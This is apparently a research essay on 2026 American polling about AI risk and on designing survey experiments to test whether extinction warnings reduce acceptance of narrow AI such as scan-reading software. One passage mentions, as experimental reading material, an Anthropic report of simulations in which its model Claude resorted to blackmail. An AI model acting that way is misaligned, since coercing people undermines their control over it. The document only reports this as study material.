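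A condition in the question can have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects the safeguards to work could give the same answer, so the result doesn't show how likely respondents think harm is.

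### What people take "AI" to mean

NBC's question used the phrase "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", without explaining what the term meant. One of the regular questions in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes AI as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". These examples probably lead respondents to picture general-purpose models like ChatGPT rather than software that reads medical scans or predicts rain.

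When a poll doesn't define AI, respondents can have several kinds in mind at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose chief worry was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. Self-driving software is narrow AI, while the film is about something much closer to strong AI. In that poll, which the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran in September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast". We can't tell from that figure which kind of AI they had in mind.

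Naming a field in the question can also change the answers. When asked about AI "in science and technology" in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) survey, 45.4% of respondents agreed that it would make life better for the average person and 34.9% that it would make life worse. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which asked about AI in people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good. The samples and the rest of the wording also differed, so the gap cannot all be attributed to the field. Even in the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes.

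An early American survey handled the problem better than many later ones. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had YouGov question 2,000 adults, who read a short explanation of AI before answering. Among them, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Zhang and Dafoe then asked separately about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outdo the typical person at almost every economically important task, which is close to strong AI as defined here. Support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%. So people already distinguished somewhat between AI and something like strong AI more than four years before ChatGPT.

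### The Politico poll of September 2026

Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. The week was unusual because, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a researcher had just quit Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI firms to slow down together.

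In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Most of the coverage reported the total of these, 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore. The remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

The headline depends on whether an editor counts the 26% who called the risk "moderate." If they count, most Americans think AI could destroy humanity. If they don't, 37% see a serious danger, and an editor could just as accurately write that fewer than four in ten do. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* puts the larger number in the title and the word "moderate" only in the text. It also describes people as afraid, and Landymore's title describes them as terrified, but the question was about the size of the risk, and someone can think a risk is moderate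 without being afraid of it.

Still, counting "moderate" is defensible, because even a moderate risk of extinction would be appalling. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist and one of the people raising the alarm that month, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who agreed with him might choose either "moderate" or "significant". But "moderate" has no fixed meaning, so the 26% may include both people who share Hubinger's estimate and people who had never thought about the question and picked a comfortable-sounding answer.

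Second-hand reports add their own errors. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish newspaper report, puts the share choosing "moderate" at a third of the sample, which would not fit the total of 63%, and at 70% among Kamala Harris's voters. Landymore gives 70% as the share of her voters who chose "moderate" or higher. The safest habit is to find the pollster's own table and add up the categories again.

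Other polls from the same year used different questions, and their results vary just as widely. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ipsos's October poll asked about a list of possible consequences. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on 3,008 registered voters who answered before the September warnings.

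| Poll | What the question was about | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| *Politico*, September | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Moderate or higher | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | As above | Very concerned | 38% |
| *Politico*, September | As above | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
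| ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |
| Jain, May–June | Chance of extinction because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| *Politico*, September | As above | Almost certain | 17% |

The polls' results differ less when the answers are read strictly than they do in the headlines. In the autumn, around a third of Americans gave an answer that expresses serious worry about extinction, about half as many as the headlines suggest.

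People can also worry about AI without treating it as a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. Some may feel they can do nothing about it, and others may not hold the opinion firmly. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second. Many people changed their answers, even though the national result hardly changed.

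*Politico*'s poll also asked whether AI leaders meant their warnings. Cumhuriyet reports that about half of the sample thought they did, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. This is limited evidence on whether alarm works as advertising, because the question measured beliefs about the executives' motives, not whether the warnings made anyone want the product. Believing that the executives are sincere is also different from trusting them. Later that month, Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

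### Pause, slow down or stop

The third *Politico* figure, 48% for a pause, comes from a choice between two positions. As *Cumhuriyet* paraphrases them, one was that AI had become good enough and development should be suspended to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Another 31% chose continuing, and 22% didn't know.

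Someone who likes today's AI but sees no need for more, such as a radiologist who is fond of her scan software, could choose the first option. So the 48% cannot count as opposition to narrow AI, or as evidence that alarm about strong AI has spilled over to it.

*Politico*'s poll also offered no option between pausing and carrying on. Two days later, CBS News released a poll that included one. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported as its headline finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were pessimistic on balance but optimistic about scientific advances.

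Quinnipiac offered respondents four positions on what American AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose the middle option, to slow down. Stopping until a safety check is more or less a pause, and support for it was 18 points below the 48% who backed a pause in *Politico*'s poll two weeks earlier. Many of that 48% would probably have chosen "slow down" if they could. But the two Quinnipiac answers together come to 77%, so a campaigner for restraint can quote the more careful question without weakening the case.

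When a poll question describes a problem along with a bill to fix it, people tend to approve of the bill. Common Dreams also reported a September poll by Data for Progress in which more than two thirds of likely voters backed a bill to pause advanced AI until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. An opponent's description of the same bill would presumably lower the figure.

### AI in general and AI for one job

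To learn what people think of narrow AI, a pollster has to ask about one task at a time. People usually approve of AI for a specific task more than they approve of AI in general.

Pew's June survey asked the same 3,488 people a general question about AI and a specific one about reading medical scans. When asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were open to AI reading scans with a human reviewing the result, another 6% were open to AI doing it alone, and 26% were not open to it.

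Of the Americans polled, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 66% were open to having it read scans. Even if everyone outside the worried 52% were open to AI reading scans, they would make up only 48% of the sample, so at least 18% must have been both worried and open to it. The true figure is probably a good deal higher.

| Use | Source | What people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Pew, 2025 | 74% think AI should play a role |
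| Detecting financial crime | Pew, 2025 | 70% think AI should play a role |
| Reading medical scans | Pew, 2026 | 60% open to it with human review, 6% without, 26% not open |
| Diagnosing patients | Pew, 2026 | 47% open to it with human review, 3% without, 41% not open |
| Medical research and discoveries | Annenberg, 2026 | 57% expect a positive effect, 16% a negative one |

The first two rows come from Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), which reports that people were also comfortable with AI helping to develop medicines but not with it having a role in religion or relationships. The rows can't be ranked against each other, because agreeing that AI "should play a role" commits people to much less than being open to it in their own care.

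Wording matters even within Pew's survey. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks like diagnoses and treatments, and 30% were comfortable. Yet half were open to AI making diagnoses when the answer options included one with a human check. A company selling diagnostic software and a critic could each cite a figure from this survey that supports their position.

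Annenberg's surveys show the same gap over a wider range of subjects. In February and March, 17% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, and 42% expected a negative one. Of the same people, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, so at least 40% expected AI to benefit medical research but did not expect it to benefit the country overall. Medical research was the only one of 13 subjects across two surveys on which optimists outnumbered pessimists. On privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one.

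Some narrow uses of AI are unpopular in their own right. In March 2026, CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found Americans comfortable with AI for proofreading and online searches but much less so with AI driving their taxis, doing their taxes or making medical diagnoses. They were less comfortable with tasks where a mistake would do more harm. Of all the healthcare tasks in Pew's survey, people were least open to AI deciding insurance claims. Someone can dislike the idea of a computer refusing to pay for an operation without having heard of superintelligence.

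Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll found support for using AI to identify suspects, although people were wary of AI in general. That support may not extend to other police uses, such as software that predicts who will commit a crime, so a single question about "AI in policing" is too broad.

All these figures come from the United States. The British government survey on trust in AI pointed to a similar gap, but the gap could be much wider or narrower in a country where news coverage of AI is more favorable.

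### What the gap leaves open

The gap between general dislike of AI and approval of specific uses is good evidence that people can judge uses separately. It rules out the simplest version of spillover, in which everyone who fears AI refuses all of it. Warnings about extinction are unlikely to explain all of the general dislike. In the October Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Low trust in business may also contribute. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

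But the gap between the answers to Pew's two questions does not show that alarm has no effect, because Pew measured two opinions at the same time, not one opinion with and without warnings about strong AI. Suppose that 75% of Americans would have been open to AI reading scans without those warnings, and that the warnings lowered this to the 66% Pew found. More than 20 million adults would have changed their minds, and the gap would still be there.

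People's general feelings about AI and their approval of specific uses do seem to go together. In Annenberg's spring survey, 31% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to help medical research, compared with 72% of heavy users. CBS found that people who wouldn't want AI driving their taxi or handling their finances were also more likely to say the military shouldn't use it for analysis. Pew Research Center (2026) found that people more concerned about AI were far less likely to use chatbots for health than those more excited about it, though chatbots are not narrow AI.

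None of these patterns proves spillover either, since people's experience with AI or their distrust of AI companies could explain all of them.

The answers about human review matter as much as the totals. Only 6% would let AI read scans alone, and for many uses of narrow AI the savings come from needing fewer people to check its work. Alarm might leave the 66% unchanged and still make people insist on human review. A poll that merged the two answers into "open to AI" would not show that effect.

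## How to design a test for spillover

A survey experiment can compare people who have just read a warning about strong AI with similar people who have not, a comparison that polls lack. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists, random assignment lets researchers treat the difference between the groups' answers as the effect of the message, plus some random noise.

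### Four groups

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Strong-AI warning | "Scientists warn that future AI, better than people at almost everything, could escape human control and wipe out humanity." |
| Present-harm warning | "Police warn that criminals are using AI to copy people's voices and trick their relatives into sending money." |
| Exemption | The strong-AI warning, plus "This danger does not come from AI built for one job, such as forecasting the weather." |

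If people who read the strong-AI warning are less willing than the control group to have software read their scans, the warning has spilled over. The present-harm group shows whether this effect is specific to warnings about extinction. If a story about voice fraud puts off just as many people, any bad news about AI may have the same effect, and critics have no particular reason to blame people who warn about extinction. The present harm must be unrelated to the narrow uses in the questions, because a warning about faulty scan software would directly put people off scan software.

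The exemption group tests the easiest remedy. The extra sentence mentions weather forecasting rather than scans because vouching for scan software would advertise it. If this group is keener on scan software than the control group, the sentence may be advertising it anyway.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the published experiment closest to this design, but its 19 outcomes did not include willingness to use a particular application. Participants in Bingaman's experiment with film images, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI in general.

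### What to ask

Questions about narrow uses of AI should come before the question about strong AI, because asking the control group whether AI might wipe out humanity is itself a warning. The question about strong AI then shows whether the warning made the treatment group more worried. If it didn't, the experiment can't show whether worry about strong AI spreads to narrow uses.

People say whether they would accept the technology for a few narrow uses, such as reading a scan, forecasting a storm or spotting a stolen bank card. A random half of each group reads that "AI" does the job, and the other half reads that "software" does. If acceptance falls only when the word "AI" appears, the fear probably spreads to these uses because of the shared name.

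The questions should also specify the human's role. *Most Women Are Comfortable With AI-Assisted Mammography* (Thompson, 2025) reported that 71% of the women surveyed accepted AI as a backup to the radiologist, while under 5% were comfortable with AI alone. The survey went to breast-screening patients over seven months in 2023, according to RSNA's *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography*. A warning can hardly lower a figure already under 5%. It is better to let people choose between AI alone, AI with a radiologist and a radiologist alone, which would show any shift towards human review.

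A survey should ask about perceived risk and willingness separately, because someone may think scan software riskier after a warning and still want it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) describes a survey that did this for ten applications. The survey should also ask people who refuse why they did. In a Norwegian survey covered by AuntMinnie's *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies*, the most common concern about AI in breast screening was that machines would take over and human contact would disappear (30.2%), ahead of missed cancers (25.4%). "Machines will take over" could mean that AI will replace radiologists or that it will take control of the world, so respondents who give this answer need a follow-up question.

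Survey answers have no real consequences for the people giving them, so the experiment needs one real choice. AuntMinnie's *Study shows women will pay for AI breast cancer screening exam* describes a programme at ten American clinical practices in which women could sign up for an AI-assisted review of their mammogram. Researchers could show each group its message, and the control group nothing, just before a similar offer, then count who signs up. The programme found 43% more cancers per woman screened among those who enrolled. The lead researcher works for the company behind it, and women who enrol may differ from those who don't. But if even part of that gain is real, the experiment could lead a frightened patient to miss an early diagnosis. An ethics board would probably want every patient to hear the case for the AI review before she decides, which would weaken the warning. Researchers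 may have to settle for a choice with lower stakes, such as signing up for AI storm alerts.

### How many people

Let p1 be the share of the control group who accept a narrow use and p2 the share among people who read the warning. The number needed in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means a warning with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of experiments. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real fall.

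For a fall from 60% to 57%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2451) ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,200 people per group and nearly 17,000 across four groups. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes only about 380 per group. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had 4,800 people in four groups, or 1,200 per group. With that many people, an experiment on this yes-or-no question would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall.

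Asking about the narrow use both before and after the message reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can adjust for each person's initial opinion. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.64, as in Annenberg's repeated interviews about AI's effect on the country, about 2,500 people per group would be enough. However, asking twice gives participants a strong hint about the test's purpose.

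To show that the fall is three points larger with the word "AI" than without it, researchers need about four times as many people, or 17,000 per group. Most budgets can't cover that many, so the comparison will usually detect only a large difference.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across their three experiments. Even if none were true, three or four would pass a 5% test by chance. Researchers testing for spillover should therefore name one main comparison before collecting data and correct the other tests for multiple comparisons.

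Researchers also have to question participants again some weeks later, because an effect that fades within days will not keep many people away from a clinic. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a five-wave study of messages about climate change, 32% of a single message's effect remained after a week. If a three-point fall shrank that much, only one point would be left, and detecting it would take about 38,000 people per group. The follow-up can therefore confirm that a large effect lasts, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

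In the same study, 83% of the effect of three messages remained after a week, but the advantage of repetition was gone by the eighth week. News readers see warnings for years, so a one-message experiment may understate the effect of the headlines. Testing for a cumulative effect is difficult, however. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that testing whether repeated doses of partisan news add up would take an unrealistic number of people.

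### The ratio of the two effects

Suppose the warning raises the share of people worried about strong AI by 10 points and lowers acceptance of scan software by 2. Dividing 2 by 10 gives a ratio of 0.2, or one fewer person accepting scan software for every five who become worried. The ratio is useful because it seems to apply to other warnings. By that ratio, a campaign that worried another 20% of the public would lower acceptance of scan software by 4 points.

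That prediction depends on the warning affecting acceptance only through worry about strong AI, an assumption statisticians call the exclusion restriction. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) explains why messages often violate it. For example, calling an imaginary country "a democracy" in a survey also changes where people think it is.

A warning about extinction could likewise lower trust in the companies that make AI, particularly if it quotes a chief executive. If 1.5 of the 2 lost points come from people who no longer trust the makers of scan software, worry about strong AI accounts for only 0.5, and the true ratio is 0.05. A warning that raised worry just as much without lowering trust would cause a quarter of the loss. The ratio can also understate the harm from worry, because a warning that makes AI seem more capable may make some people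 keener on scan software.

A warning about strong AI may also change how much people trust AI companies or how capable they think today's AI is. Researchers can ask about both and compare the groups' answers. Dafoe and colleagues found that telling people to consider a scenario in the abstract didn't prevent such side effects. Specifying a detail did, but only for that detail and others closely tied to it. So a question could say that a public hospital built the scan software, which would address distrust of companies but not other side effects.

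The 2-point fall is an effect of that particular warning, whatever the ratio is. The ratio is also useless when the warning barely raises worry, because dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result.

### What can go wrong

**Participants may guess the study's purpose** and give the answers they think the researchers want. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) told a random share of participants what the study was about, across five surveys with more than 12,000 people, and the results didn't change. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

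That is reassuring for large effects, but less so for a fall of three points. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) hinted to participants in 11 standard tasks what they hoped to find, and used the responses to estimate limits on the distortion. These limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about six points on a yes-or-no question that 60% of people accept. Ordinary participants get no such hints, so the usual distortion should be smaller, but a spillover experiment should still include a small extra group that is told the hypothesis. If their answers move towards it, the main result is suspect.

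**Participants may already be alarmed.** By September 2026 most Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. One more warning may not affect people who have already heard many, even if the first few put them off narrow AI such as scan software. A sign of this is that the control group is very worried and the group that read the warning is little or no more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median guest at a Harvard event put the risk at 40–60% before the talk began. With such audiences, researchers can instead give some people a reassuring message about strong AI and see whether their acceptance of narrow AI rises.

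**Participants drop out unevenly.** Suppose 1,000 people read the warning, 600 of them would accept scan software, and the warning changes nobody's mind. If 100 of the other 400 find the warning upsetting and close the survey, 600 of the remaining 900 accept the software. The warning then appears to have raised acceptance from 60% to 67%.

Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, recommend plotting how many people in each group drop out at each question. Dropout limits whom the results describe if it happens before people see the message, and can bias the comparison between groups if it happens after. Sixty percent of the 131 articles they checked in a journal devoted to experiments didn't mention dropout.

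Researchers can calculate the worst-case effect of missing participants by assuming that everyone missing from one group would have accepted and everyone missing from the other would have refused, then swapping the assumptions. If 4% are missing from each group and acceptance appears to fall by three points, the true change could be anything from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 1.1.

A warning about strong AI should not also criticise narrow AI. A message that goes from hospital software to human extinction will lower acceptance of hospital software by criticising it directly, which isn't spillover. Before the experiment, a separate group of readers should say which kind of AI each message is about. The experiment's results are a poorer check, because a warning only about strong AI could also make people worry more about present harms.

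**Some participants are inattentive, and some are bots.** Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a human, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific, one of the survey companies, paid for the study and built the detector. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) matched workers' own ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions and also found AI help in only about 1%.

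If 16% of answers ignored the message, a three-point fall would appear as a 2.5-point fall, and researchers would need about 6,000 people per group to detect it. They can't rely on cleaning the data afterwards, because *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found no single method that dependably solves the problem. Nor can they save money by replacing participants with AI. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), simulated answers missed the real ones by 12 points on average, four times the fall this experiment is designed to detect.

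### How to conclude that there is no effect worth caring about

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so finding no significant fall would not show that spillover is absent, though people who warn about strong AI will be tempted to announce that it is. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

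An equivalence test does better. Nobody can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers decide in advance how small a change would be too small to matter, say anything under three points either way. After the experiment they work out a 90% confidence interval for the change in acceptance:

(p2 − p1) ± 1.645 × √{[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ n}

If the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points, they can reject any effect of three points or more. The interval is 90% and not the usual 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one against a three-point fall and one against a three-point rise. The ordinary test against zero still uses the 95% interval. Together the tests have four possible outcomes, shown here for a control group with 60% acceptance:

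| People per group | Observed fall | 90% interval for the change | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 1 point | −2.8 to +0.8 | No | No effect worth caring about |
| 1,200 | 1 point | −4.3 to +2.3 | No | Undetermined |
| 4,200 | 2.5 points | −4.3 to −0.7 | Yes | A real fall, possibly large enough to matter |
| 20,000 | 1.5 points | −2.3 to −0.7 | Yes | A real fall, but too small to matter |

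A newspaper would report both one-point falls in the table as "no significant effect", but only the larger experiment justifies saying that the warning did no serious harm.

If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 4,600 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within three points of zero. Critics of the warnings care only about harm, so researchers could instead test only whether they can rule out a fall of three points or more. Lakens's textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, calls this a test for non-inferiority. It needs about 3,300 people per group here, but it couldn't show that warnings make narrow AI more popular. Isager's tutorial describes a three-sided test that checks for harm, benefit and an effect too small to matter in one procedure, with no loss of power compared with the two-sided version.

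The limit is hard to choose, and researchers may be tempted to base it on their budget. Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a limit should use the smallest effect they have enough people to detect. In his example, with 100 people per group, that is 0.414 standard deviations. For scan software it would be about 20 points, so researchers running a small experiment could dismiss the loss of nearly a fifth of all patients as negligible.

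The limit should depend on how much harm is done when a patient refuses an AI reading. Among a million people offered one, a three-point fall in acceptance means 30,000 more refusals. A company selling the software might consider 3,000 serious, while someone who expects a catastrophe from strong AI might consider 300,000 unimportant. Each could set a limit before seeing the data, and researchers can publish the whole interval so that readers can apply their own.

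## What warnings about AI have done in experiments

No published experiment appears to test spillover directly by warning people about strong AI and then asking whether they would accept a narrow use, such as scan software. Researchers have tested messages about AI since at least 2020, but they either warned about something other than strong AI or didn't ask about accepting narrow uses. Their results still make some versions of spillover look more plausible than others.

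An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi may partly answer whether alarm about strong AI harms the reception of narrow AI. Hoes and Gilardi showed some people five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text, and showed the control group none. Participants then rated AI's benefits as well as its dangers. If the headlines lowered the ratings of benefits, alarm about strong AI also makes people less hopeful about AI more broadly. The article's text gives no figure for that comparison, because the study mainly tested whether the headlines drew attention away from present harms. Anyone could calculate it from the public data and code. Even a clear fall in those ratings would not show that alarm leads patients to refuse AI-read scans.

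### Articles about catastrophe and a question about doctors

The closest thing to a direct test came from a study of a different question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers think differently about AI when a text describes it as a person, for example by writing that a model "thinks". The study added a group that read alarming articles to show that a single sitting could change people's minds, because a negative result could not be trusted otherwise.

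The warnings were seven or eight pages of excerpts from three sources. One was a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Another was a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google and warning of the technology's dangers. The third was an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no training in computer science and dropped anyone who failed a quiz on the reading. That left 97 people who had read the warnings and 718 who had read neutral texts about chatbots or about systems that recommend films and products. All answered questions before and after reading.

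| Question | Change after the warnings | Change after neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| How good is AI for society? (five-point scale) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much can testing do to make AI safe? (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Might humans lose control of AI? (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| In 10–20 years, would you rather have an AI than a doctor manage your treatment? | −6 points | −2 to +2 points |
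| Will AI replace human experts? | +9 points | −3 to +4 points |

The warnings probably raised fear of losing control, although the third row seems to show a decrease. Hou and colleagues changed the questions about losing control between the two surveys to avoid repetition. Before reading, for example, people judged whether humans might rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged whether humans might be unable to turn AI off, which is harder to agree with. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read the warnings. The researchers compared those readers only with their own earlier answers, and that comparison was inconclusive.

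The clearest effect was on opinion of AI in general. Compared with the neutral readers, people who read the warnings moved about half a point down the five-point scale for AI's effect on society. Using only the warned group, the researchers calculated that the answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it had not.

The question about doctors is the one that bears on spillover. Among the 86 people who chose a side, the share who would rather have an AI manage their treatment fell by six points. That could easily be chance (p = .103), and the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about one. Only about 11% of those who went on to read about chatbots had initially wanted an AI to manage their treatment. If the people who read the warnings started at a similar level, a six-point fall would be roughly half of those who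 had wanted an AI. The experiment is therefore too small to confirm a serious fall or rule one out.

The question is also about the wrong kind of AI, because a machine that takes over someone's treatment from a doctor is much closer to strong AI than software that marks a shadow on an X-ray. A person could reject the machine because of the articles and still welcome the software.

The nine-point rise in the last row suggests that the warnings made AI look more capable, which fits the claim that alarm works as advertising. But the same readers did not become more likely to think that AI would match doctors. With 13 outcomes tested, one result this strong (p = .032) would not be surprising even if the warnings had no effect.

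The articles also mixed several messages, covering loss of control, a Microsoft chatbot that had posted offensive tweets in 2016, and Hinton's worry that AI would flood the internet with false information. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the fall came from the talk of catastrophe. On the original question, describing AI as a person had little or no immediate effect on readers of the neutral texts. Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says may matter more than whether it makes AI sound human.

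### Warning about one kind of AI and asking about another

For spillover to occur, alarm about one technology must affect attitudes to another that has little in common with it except the name "AI". In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested for this kind of effect using a much milder worry than extinction, the energy use of AI. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts warned that the electricity demand of AI technologies "such as ChatGPT" could rival that of whole countries, and two explained how AI could cut the energy that buildings use. Each message had one version citing a scientist and one citing a news article, and the choice of source made almost no difference to the answers.

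People then answered on scales from −100 to +100. In the table, a positive number for the thermostat means people moved towards the AI version.

| Question | Warning about AI's energy use | Good news about AI in buildings |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Planned use of chatbots | −9.3 | −0.6 (not significant) |
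| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | −4.1 (not significant) | +8.0 |
| AI thermostat rather than an ordinary one | +2.3 (not significant) | +11.2 |
| Public subsidies for AI heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |

The warning about chatbots reduced people's plans to use chatbots and lowered their expectations of AI for humanity, but it did not make an AI thermostat less appealing to them. It also did not significantly change their preferences for AI fridges, security cameras or washing machines. Judging by the precision of the thermostat results, the warning could have shifted preferences towards the ordinary model by at most about five points on a 200-point scale. The thermostat is a fairly demanding test because people often buy smart thermostats to save energy. If they thought of all AI as one thing,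 a warning that AI wastes energy should have counted against the AI thermostat.

The pattern resembles the gap in the polls between opinions of AI in general and of AI for a specific task. Here, though, a message lowered people's general opinion of AI without changing their preferences for particular products. Brodeur and colleagues summarize this as "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption".

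The warning may have reduced support for subsidising AI heating and cooling, even though it didn't change what people wanted to buy. That would matter for spillover that works through laws. But the fall in support was significant only when the researchers adjusted for age, income and similar traits.

The other result is that good news about AI in buildings made people more likely to say they would buy a chatbot subscription. The researchers take this as a sign that people group different technologies together as "AI". It would be the clearest case of carry-over in these experiments, although it runs from narrow AI to a general-purpose model and comes from hope rather than fear. But this was one of several secondary outcomes, and the same message did not increase planned use of chatbots, which is odd if people had become more willing to pay for them.

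People may also treat environmental harm differently from a threat to their lives. Someone can disapprove of AI's electricity use and still buy a smart thermostat, just as many people disapprove of the emissions from air travel and still fly. Fear of machines escaping human control might more easily make people wary of a camera in their living room.

Warnings about a product reduce trust in it, as an experiment on health information shows. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 Americans to five groups. One saw only the usual small print saying that AI can make mistakes. The other four also read a series of cards about the risks of chatbots, each with an example health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale in the small-print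 group and 2.73 among those who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about chatbots' risks in general. If, as this suggests, warnings matter more the closer they are to the use in question, a warning about superintelligence should have only a small effect on trust in software that reads scans. But the experiment compared only two warnings about the same product, both illustrated with health examples, so the result may not extend that far.

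Zhou and colleagues also asked how comfortable people were using a chatbot rather than a web search for five tasks. The cards reduced the preference for chatbots by 0.29 standard deviations for medical questions and 0.30 for help with living with an impairment. For emotional companionship, the reduction was only 0.07, and people in every group still preferred the chatbot. The estimates are too imprecise to establish the researchers' conclusion that the effect depends on the task, though it may be right. The effect could be anywhere from −0.50 to −0.08 for medical questions and from −0.26 to +0.14 for companionship, so the two might be the same.

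The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Trust fell on every measure, including whether people thought chatbots were honest and whether they would share personal details with them. A warning can therefore make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good uses from bad ones, which is what critics of alarm fear on a larger scale.

### Support for AI in general

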